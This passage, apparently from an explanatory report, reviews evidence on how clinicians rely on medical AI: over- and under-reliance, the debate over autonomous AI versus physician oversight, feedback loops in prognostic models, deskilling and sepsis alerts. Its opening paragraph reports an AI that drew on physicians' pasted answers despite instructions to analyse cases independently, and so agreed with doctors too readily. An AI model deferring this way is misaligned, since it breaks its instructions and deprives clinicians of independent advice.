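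The researchers also noticed that when physicians consulted the AI second, and pasted in their own answers along with the case, the AI seemed to draw on those answers even though its instructions told it to analyse the case independently first. It may then agree with the doctor too readily, so that the doctor has good advice to accept or refuse less often.

### An AI that doctors stopped opening

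Clinicians can also under-rely on an AI by never looking at its advice. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, a system combining several LLMs, in a busy emergency department. The trial was published in *Nature Medicine*. One unit had access to SHAKED and a parallel unit did not, and together they treated 1,138 patients. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate.

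Use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study period. It also fell within shifts, as each additional hour on duty reduced the odds that a physician would open the software by 28%. If a physician had a 68% chance of opening it at the start of a shift and the odds kept falling at that rate, the chance would be 36% after four hours and 13% after eight.

Yesil's explanation, fatigue, is plausible, but doctors may also have had different work to do late in a shift. Researchers often expect tired people to rely more on a machine, which makes sense when it saves a step, as when its answer is already on the screen, but these doctors had to make an extra effort to get the advice. They were more likely to use the system for radiology consultations, so they seem to have chosen when it was worth the time.

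A doctor who skips good advice has under-relied on it only if their own decision was wrong. Patients may not have been worse off when doctors stopped opening the software. The average stay was 4.9 hours in both units, and the researchers detected no adverse events.

### Why a high override rate can be reasonable

The same caution applies to override rates. In the hypothetical hospital described earlier, 30 of the 100 flagged patients deteriorated, so staff who examined every flagged patient and made no mistakes would override 70% of alerts. If they dismissed 80 alerts, including 10 for patients who went on to deteriorate, the override rate would rise only to 80%, but they would have ignored a third of the correct alerts. In the unit where the condition was rarer, even staff who made no mistakes would override 92% of alerts. To know whether overriding is a problem, a hospital has to check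 what happened to the patients whose alerts were dismissed.

Experiments can measure how often clinicians reject good advice because the researchers know which advice is good. In Festor and colleagues' intensive care simulation, physicians would have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*. In some, clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing an AI make a mistake, even though its performance was still within the expected range.

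Hospitals can stop staff overlooking an alert by sending it straight to people who must respond. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) describes an evaluation of software that automatically called a hospital's rapid-response team. The team went out more often, and fewer inpatients died. This was an association, so other changes in care could explain some or all of the difference.

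### Could a doctor's oversight make a good AI worse?

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that LLMs already rival or outperform physicians at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They also argue that once an AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having physicians correct it will probably make the results worse.

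The main evidence in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. When people were better than the AI, combining the two improved results. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, though it can still do better than people alone, as it did in the endoscopy study. The essay also cites a review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

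In an interview reported by Southwick (2026) in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Emanuel reasoned that the better the AI becomes, the more likely it is that a doctor who overrules it is making a mistake. The formula for disagreements given earlier supports his reasoning. If an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the AI would be right in 99.6% of their disagreements.

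But doctors can improve on even a very accurate AI if they overrule it only where they know it is weak, rather than at every disagreement. Their helpful refusals need only outnumber their harmful ones. The endoscopists had 165 harmful refusals and 55 helpful ones. Such counts also treat all mistakes as equal, although stopping one lethal overdose may do more good than several slightly worse prescriptions do harm. And epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that the essay makes an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

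Three of the four authors have commercial interests in the subject. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father Vinod has invested in Curai Health and OpenAI. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece in The Medical Republic, reports that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. These interests are a reason to check how the authors chose their evidence, though they do not refute the argument. epocrates reports that the authors dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. The objection is fair because newer models are much stronger, but much of the essay's own evidence also comes from models that companies have since replaced.

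### Replies from physicians

The American Medical Association responded mainly with an argument about the role of doctors. Its chief executive, John Whyte, wrote that "medicine is not a collection of tasks" and told Axios, in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that physicians have to stay in the loop. In *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), the association holds physicians responsible for weighing competing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals. A patient may well want a doctor for these reasons even if the AI diagnoses better. But the framework offers no evidence that a doctor's review makes an AI's diagnoses more accurate, and the association has an interest in the outcome because it represents physicians.

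In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, the physician Sumant Ranji makes an objection that is easier to test, that doing better on measurable steps, such as following guidelines, does not necessarily make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial of LLM support in Kenyan primary care clinics, where the AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure, the main outcome.

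The Kenyan trial is a good reason to measure outcomes. It is weaker evidence on whether AI would do better alone, because clinicians still made the decisions. Emanuel could reply that the clinicians may have ignored some of the AI's good advice.

### The GPT-4 trial and later evidence

The best-known evidence that doctors make poor use of good advice is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues. The researchers gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as ordinary medical resources. Graders scored the answers on the same elements as in the Qazi trial.

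| | Median score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% |
| Physicians without GPT-4 | 74% |

The 2-point difference between the groups of physicians was not statistically significant, and the trial's results were compatible with anything from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain.

The trial can't show how much of the 16-point gap between GPT-4 alone and physicians with GPT-4 came from ignored advice, because nobody recorded what the physicians thought before they consulted the model. Sánchez notes that the proposed explanations, including poor prompts and attachment to a first impression, remain untested. The researchers had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own, and more than half of the physicians had used the chatbot less than once a month or never. Many may therefore not have received the answer that scored 92%.

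The later trial by Everett and colleagues supports this explanation. It used the same cases and scoring as the first trial, but a facilitator showed the physicians how to paste the whole case into a system designed for the task. They scored 82% or 85%, depending on the order, compared with 75% for physicians using ordinary resources. The AI alone did not score significantly better than the physicians with AI (its score is given as 87% in the results section and 90% in the abstract). Most of the first trial's gap had disappeared, although these physicians may also have been more used to chatbots.

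Physicians also benefited from GPT-4 in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of treatment decisions in which 92 physicians were given five cases. Those who used it scored higher but took longer, according to *AI Consilium*, and did not clearly outperform the model alone.

Written cases give an AI an advantage because a clinician has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which facts to include. A 2026 study in *Science* reduced this advantage by using real records from a Boston emergency department. An OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The model still worked only from text, and KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports that the researchers rejected the idea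 of replacing doctors. The study compared the model with physicians working without it, so it did not test whether physician oversight would have improved the model's diagnoses.

Few studies follow patients far enough to answer this question. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions and planning reviewed by Strong and colleagues, four judged success by patient outcomes. A direct test would randomly assign suitable patients to an AI's decisions alone or to the same AI with a physician who could overrule it, then compare the two groups' health. Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in real care, and says that unresolved questions of regulation, liability and payment are holding it back.

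## Does experience with an AI correct misplaced trust?

Clinicians may use the same AI for months without learning when to trust it. Experiments suggest that people learn this if they find out after each case whether the AI was right. Hospital staff often can't find out, because they act on a prediction before anyone knows the outcome, and their action changes the outcome.

### Physicians and a meaningless label

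*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice that an AI's labels meant nothing. Physicians recruited online decided whether to give a drug still under development to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians saw only the patient's label before each decision, and immediately afterwards learned whether the patient had recovered.

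In one experiment, the drug raised the recovery rate from 20% to 70%, whatever the label. In the other, it had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | Drug worked (105 physicians) | Drug did nothing (118 physicians) |
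|---|---|---|
| "High" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "high" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The physicians had more than ten years' experience on average. They gave "high" patients the drug more often and thought it worked better for them, although both groups responded identically. When the drug worked, they did not give it to 44% of the "low" patients, whose chance of recovery it would have raised from 20% to 70%. When the drug had no effect, they still rated it moderately effective or better. Internet volunteers had shown the same pattern in a 2025 study by the same researchers, so medical training seems to have offered little protection.

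### How acting on a label can seem to prove it

Physicians who follow a meaningless label can create evidence in its favour. At the treatment rates in the experiment where the drug worked, 100 patients with each label would fare like this:

| | "High" | "Low" |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 89 | 56 |
| Treated and recovered | 63 | 39 |
| Untreated and recovered | 2 | 9 |
| All who recovered | 65 | 48 |

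A physician who compared the two groups would see 65% of the "high" patients recover and 48% of the "low" ones, as the labels predicted. The whole difference came from the physician's decisions about whom to treat. Comparing only treated patients would have shown a 70% recovery rate in both groups.

This can't be the full explanation, because the ratings differed just as much when the drug did nothing. In that experiment, 70% of both groups recovered regardless of how many received the drug, so following the label produced no gap in recovery rates. Physicians may have counted successes instead of comparing rates. On average, they would have seen about 16 treated "high" patients recover and about 8 treated "low" patients. Or they may simply have repeated the label in their ratings. Physicians who treated more "low" patients also rated the drug more effective for those patients. Counting successes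 could explain this, but so could doubt about the label, which would have led physicians both to treat more "low" patients and to rate the drug higher for them.

Physicians may also have failed to subtract the recoveries that would have happened without treatment. They rated the drug nearly 70 for "high" patients, close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered in both experiments. When the drug worked, they had little evidence of how many patients would recover without it, because the average physician left only about 3 of the 30 "high" patients untreated. But when the drug did nothing, they left about 19 of the 30 "low" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of those recover. That gave them good reason to doubt the drug, yet they rated it 47 for these patients.

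Some of this deference may have been reasonable. Vinas and colleagues point out that the physicians knew nothing about the disease and probably assumed the AI had been validated. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and 30 patients per label are not much evidence against a validated system. The researchers still argue that the ratings, at least, should have reflected the recoveries. This argument is most convincing for the useless drug, because the instructions had said that its effectiveness was still unproven.

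The experiments can't show that the AI had any special influence, because no group received the same labels from a person. The study with internet volunteers did not explicitly attribute the labels to an AI, which suggests labels can mislead people regardless of who supplies them. In the experiment where the drug worked, physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more closely.

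### Feedback that shows whether the AI was right

People can correct misplaced trust in an AI when they get clear feedback on its advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on repeated conversations with an AI adviser. Participants adjusted to the quality of its advice only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that information, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

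In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only an AI's confidence in an answer, judged whether the answer was right, and learned immediately whether they had judged correctly. Their judgments steadily improved, even when the AI's confidence was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The task was far simpler than treating a patient.

The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* also learned an outcome after every case, but they could not tell from a recovery whether the label was right. To work that out, they had to tally outcomes separately for treated and untreated patients with each label, then compare the four tallies. The difference in feedback probably explains much of the difference in learning, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

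Clinicians may lose trust in an AI without getting better at spotting its errors. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found that radiographers reported less trust in an AI during a study in which it was sometimes wrong. The AI's advice improved their accuracy in most conditions, but not when the advice was wrong.

Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* were tired of seeing an AI mistake nipple shadows and heart-monitor leads for disease, and wanted a quick way to mark its output as wrong. Their reports could help developers fix these errors, but would leave out any wrong output that the radiologists had believed.

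### Alerts that prevent what they predict

Even a complete record of what happened to each patient may not show whether a prediction was right.

| Prediction | Response | Outcome if the prediction was right | Outcome if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure will fall dangerously | Early treatment that works | No fall | No fall |
| Patient will not recover | Staff withdraw life support | Death | Death |
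| Patient will recover | Staff continue treatment | Recovery | No recovery |

Only the prediction of recovery leads to different outcomes depending on whether it was right.

The blood-pressure example comes from *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), which describes a hypothetical model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond with fluids and a steroid, and if the treatment works, the predicted drop in blood pressure never happens.

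Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop low blood pressure if nobody treated them, and treatment prevents half of those cases. The hospital will record 30 cases, so the alert's positive predictive value will appear to be 30% instead of 60%. More effective treatment will make the model look even less accurate, and staff may stop trusting an alert that helped protect 30 patients.

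Staff can also trust such an alert too much. The 40 patients who were never going to develop low blood pressure will stay well after treatment, and a nurse may remember them as successes. In total, 70 patients stay well, and a nurse could see them all as rescues or all as false alarms, depending on whether the nurse believes in the system.

Forecasts that a patient will return to hospital after discharge have the same problem, because they may prompt help that keeps the patient at home and makes the forecast wrong (*When Predictions Shape Reality*, 2026). *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) adds that hospitals often offer help, such as a follow-up phone call, to everyone above a fixed risk score. Nobody can then see how similar patients would have done without it. A randomised trial solves this by leaving some high-risk patients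 without this help, so researchers can compare their outcomes with the forecast.

### Poor prognoses that end treatment

A forecast of a poor outcome can make that outcome more likely if staff respond by withholding treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital where patients can be put on a machine that adds oxygen to the blood only if a model predicts at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient does not get the machine and dies, as do similar patients. When developers retrain the model on these deaths, its estimate for such patients falls to 0%. The machine may since have improved enough to help them, but the hospital cannot find out because none of them receive it.

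Standard measures of accuracy can miss this kind of harm. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of a hospital that decides to reserve radiotherapy for the end-stage cancer patients expected to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter expected survival, so they lose the treatment, but fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. With invented survival rates, the change might look like this:

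| Alive after six months | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |

Researchers often score a model on how well it separates survivors from other patients, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If the two groups are the same size, this model's score rises from 0.60 to 0.70 after the hospital starts using it, because more patients with fast-growing tumours have died.

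van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in the setting they analyse, a model whose predicted risks are well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts acting on it has not changed any outcomes, so it was no use for choosing treatment. A fall in accuracy may mean that patients are benefiting.

Doctors face the same problem as in these hypothetical examples when they treat patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) explain in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* that if doctors withdraw life support because of a poor prognosis, they cannot learn from the patient's death whether the prognosis was right. Keeping every such patient alive to find out could leave some of them in a condition that they and their families wanted to avoid.

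The mistakes can also carry over to new tests, including AI that analyses brain waves. Suppose an older test and the AI both wrongly predict a poor outcome, and the patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment because of the older test. Researchers will count the death as a correct prediction by the AI, even if the doctors never saw the AI's result. Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies of prognostic tests reported withholding even the results of the test under study from the treating doctors.

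In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many of 1,431 patients who had died at one American centre might have recovered. The study's forecasts came from doctors, not AI. Most of the patients had died after doctors withdrew life support. Small groups drawn from 38 experts estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

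| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert gave this estimate | All experts gave this estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 64% of patients | 16% of patients |
| 10% or more | 14% of patients | 1% of patients |

The experts often disagreed about whether a patient had any realistic chance of recovery, but they rarely thought recovery likely. Their estimates cannot replace actual outcomes, and knowing that the patients had died may have made the experts more pessimistic.

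Some evidence suggests that careful prognoses are seldom wrong. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a hospital that usually observed patients for at least seven days before withdrawing treatment. Some patients stayed on life support despite a poor prognosis and left hospital still unconscious. Long-term follow-up found no unexpected recoveries among them.

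That is less reassuring about decisions made sooner. In the study by Elmer and colleagues, half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis happened within about 76 hours. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* reports that the Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours after a severe brain injury. It also notes cases in which doctors delayed withdrawal to allow organ donation and the patients recovered well.

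### Does routine use of AI erode skill?

Experience with an AI may also change how well clinicians work without it, and they need that skill to notice the AI's mistakes. In the earlier example of independent errors, the AI was right in 69% of its disagreements with the clinician. If the clinician's accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, that share would rise to 79%. The clinician would then have more reason to defer, and so might get even less practice.

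The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to spot polyps in late 2021. After that, the AI was on some days and off others. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared how often the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

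| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes that winter could have contributed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. In reactions collected by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and that the extra workload might explain the result.

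The detection rate with AI also raises doubts. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points. In their Polish study, endoscopists using AI found adenomas slightly less often than they had before it was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant. A heavier workload or a change in patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI. Endoscopists might also have searched less carefully whether the AI was on or off. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers later called it hypothesis-generating.

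Losing one skill may also be acceptable if another improves. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that endoscopists who rely on AI to spot polyps can focus more on other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider this reliance safe only if the hospital preserves the skills needed when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Nobody measured whether the Polish endoscopists had shifted their attention in this way.

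A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
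|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate after it stopped using AI differed significantly from its rate before it started. Inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI, but some did few colonoscopies after losing it. They also had many more months of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced group did not benefit significantly from AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

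The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Norwegian results are also consistent with a real loss, since the confidence interval for experienced endoscopists includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%. The Polish interval includes a fall of less than 2 percentage points.

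Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which endoscopists' detection of adenomas without AI held steady after a hospital introduced AI. Those who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. But the study lasted three years, long enough for ordinary practice to make up for any skill lost through using AI.

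## How does a prediction become an order on the ward?

A hospital rule usually governs how staff respond to an AI's prediction, and a senior colleague often enforces that rule. A clinician's trust in the AI, however well judged, therefore does not always decide what happens to the patient. Nurses in particular may act on a prediction without having formed any opinion of it.

### From score to bedside

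A sepsis alert begins as a score. Software from Epic, which supplies electronic health records to more than half of American hospitals, gives each patient a new sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

The hospital chooses a threshold, and the software raises an alert when a patient's score crosses it. A protocol, the hospital's written instructions for a given situation, lists what staff should do next, such as take blood, start a drip and call a doctor. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, assigns these tasks to someone, who then goes to the bedside.

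A prediction loses information as it becomes an order. A patient whose risk score barely crosses the threshold may get the same alert as one whose score far exceeds it. The protocol lists actions but no probabilities, so the charge nurse passes on an instruction, even when the predicted rise in risk was modest.

Hospitals have good reasons for working this way. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour of delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in deaths, and a protocol saves the time each nurse would otherwise spend deciding what to do. The federal government also judges American hospitals on their sepsis care, which gives managers a reason to want the same response every time.

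Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how these steps led to a dispute at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse there for 14 years, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis. Following the protocol, the charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start IV fluids. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were not working properly. He warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

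The article does not report whether the woman had sepsis, but Hart's objection would hold either way, because her kidneys could not remove the large amount of fluid the protocol called for. If she was septic, a more accurate model would have raised the same alert, and the protocol would have led to the same order. An exception for dialysis patients might have prevented the dispute.

The account is Hart's own, and the hospital would not comment on a specific case, so it is hard to judge how much harm the fluid would have done. Hart also recognised the danger and happened to have a doctor within earshot, advantages that Hofling's nurses lacked when a stranger telephoned with an order.

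### Complying without believing

The charge nurse may have believed that the woman had sepsis, or may have thought that the protocol left no choice. Only the first would suggest automation bias, and only if the nurse had relied on the alert instead of checking independently. Someone who examines the patient, decides that the alert is probably false and follows the protocol anyway is complying without believing the alert.

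Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false alarms. Mitchell told Scientific American that hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk.

Mitchell already expects errors from AI, so training staff to expect them would not change what a nurse like Mitchell does. For that, the hospital has to change the rule, for example by letting nurses delay a risky treatment until a doctor has seen the patient. But a new rule would do little for a nurse who has stopped checking, because that nurse would see no reason to use it.

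The hospital's records show an alert followed by the prescribed action, whether staff doubted the alert but followed the protocol or trusted it without checking. A hospital could distinguish the two by asking staff, before they act, how likely the alert is to be right. If they often doubt alerts and follow the protocol anyway, the protocol needs review. If they rarely doubt even false alerts, they may not be checking them.

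Clinicians can also be right to follow an alert they don't believe. Even a doubtful alert can justify a quick look at the patient, but giving fluids to a dialysis patient requires more certainty, so a protocol shouldn't make it just as automatic.

### A model that spread before outsiders tested it

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, but the first independent validation did not appear until 2021. Until then, hospitals relied largely on the company's own evidence and on studies it had helped produce. The model was part of the record system staff already used, which may have made it look more established than it was.

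The 2021 study examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The researchers counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of stays. Its sensitivity was 33%, so it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Its positive predictive value was 12%, which means staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Since 7% of all patients had sepsis, a flagged patient was less than twice as likely to have it as the average patient.

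The Michigan researchers also calculated the area under the curve, the measure used in the radiotherapy example. Here it is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why Epic's accuracy figures differed from the Michigan researchers'. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the federal government's and left out scores that came after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that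 its definition was not clinically meaningful.

Epic disputed the results. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the threshold suited a rapid-response team that wanted to assess many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one. It also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who might otherwise have been missed.

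A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the two-thirds of sepsis cases it already missed. Changing the threshold would not have improved the area under the curve, which does not depend on it. The 183 flagged patients who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly are a better argument for the model, because an alert could have helped them. The model flagged 38 patients for each one of these, which a hospital with enough staff might consider worthwhile.

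University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when it could use only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. Its scores seem to have reflected clinicians' own suspicions. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order enters the record and can raise the score. A charge nurse who then sees an alert may take it for a second opinion, although it partly repeats the doctor's own judgment.

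### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. For each system, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

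| Health system | Threshold | Area under the curve | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one in every system. At the same sensitivity, the old version's positive predictive value was between 7% and 14%. The new version's warnings came a median of about two to ten hours before patients met the criteria for sepsis.

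Most alerts were still false. Mitchell's estimate that half of his hospital's alerts were real would be impressive by comparison, though those alerts may cover other kinds of deterioration. The thresholds also varied so much that one hospital could not safely use another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many patients it caught with its own threshold of 14.

How often an alert is right also depends on how soon sepsis must follow for it to count. In the table, an alert counts as correct if the patient developed sepsis at any later time in the hospital stay. Wong and colleagues found that only 2% to 4% of all scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours. A nurse who takes an alert to mean that the patient is becoming septic now will therefore usually be wrong, even if the patient develops sepsis days later.

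The new version seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate (a blood test often used to check for sepsis), the area under the curve fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues tested the model at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based health system, without showing its scores to clinicians. The area fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order, but did not fall when they used scores from before cultures or antibiotics. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore still depend on doctors having already begun to worry about a patient.

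Better predictions do not necessarily save lives, and Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new version reduced deaths. Epic told Scientific American that studies in clinical settings had found improved outcomes with its sepsis model. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, Epic reported that 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals used the new model and that more than 100 organisations still used the original. External tests of the original had by then produced areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

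### Who can override an alert?

Hospitals generally say that staff may use their own judgment. St. Rose Dominican told Scientific American that AI "supports, not supersedes" its care teams' expertise, and Kaiser Permanente said that its care teams make the decisions. The nurses' accounts suggest that this freedom can be hard to use. Hart refused, but the charge nurse insisted, and a doctor had to change the order. Mitchell may ignore an alert's conclusion but must still stop other work to evaluate the alert.

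Nurses can also find it hard to question a tool before a hospital adopts it. In 2023, UC Davis Health in California began trying out the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse on the unit, said that its alerts were vague and often led to nothing useful. Managers had told nurses that it could help detect strokes caused by bleeding, but Beebe pointed out that those vital signs change late in such a stroke, after slurred speech and trouble waking, which the device didn't measure. She felt that managers saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology.

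The hospital dropped the BioButton after about a year. Beebe said nurses noticed deterioration in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. UC Davis Health said only that the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitoring. Both explanations suggest that the nurses' doubts were reasonable.

Everyone in this dispute has something at stake. Unions have reason to stress what only nurses can do. Beebe represents one union, the California Nurses Association, at UC Davis. Members of another, the New York State Nurses Association, have protested that hospitals spend money on AI while wards are short of staff, and 15,000 nurses were on strike in New York City in January 2026 over staffing and workplace safety. Epic sells the software, and hospitals have reason to defend tools they have paid for.

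These interviews show that staff can feel obliged to follow alerts they doubt, but not how common this is. Nurses with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a reporter, and a nurse who overrode an alert and turned out to be wrong is unlikely to volunteer the story. The nurses have some support from people who build such tools. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, advises believing the nurse when nurses and doctors disagree about an AI tool. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, notes that models lack information about how a patient walks or answers questions. That is a good reason to let nurses challenge alerts, even though some challenges may be wrong.

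### The legal reasons to follow doubtful advice

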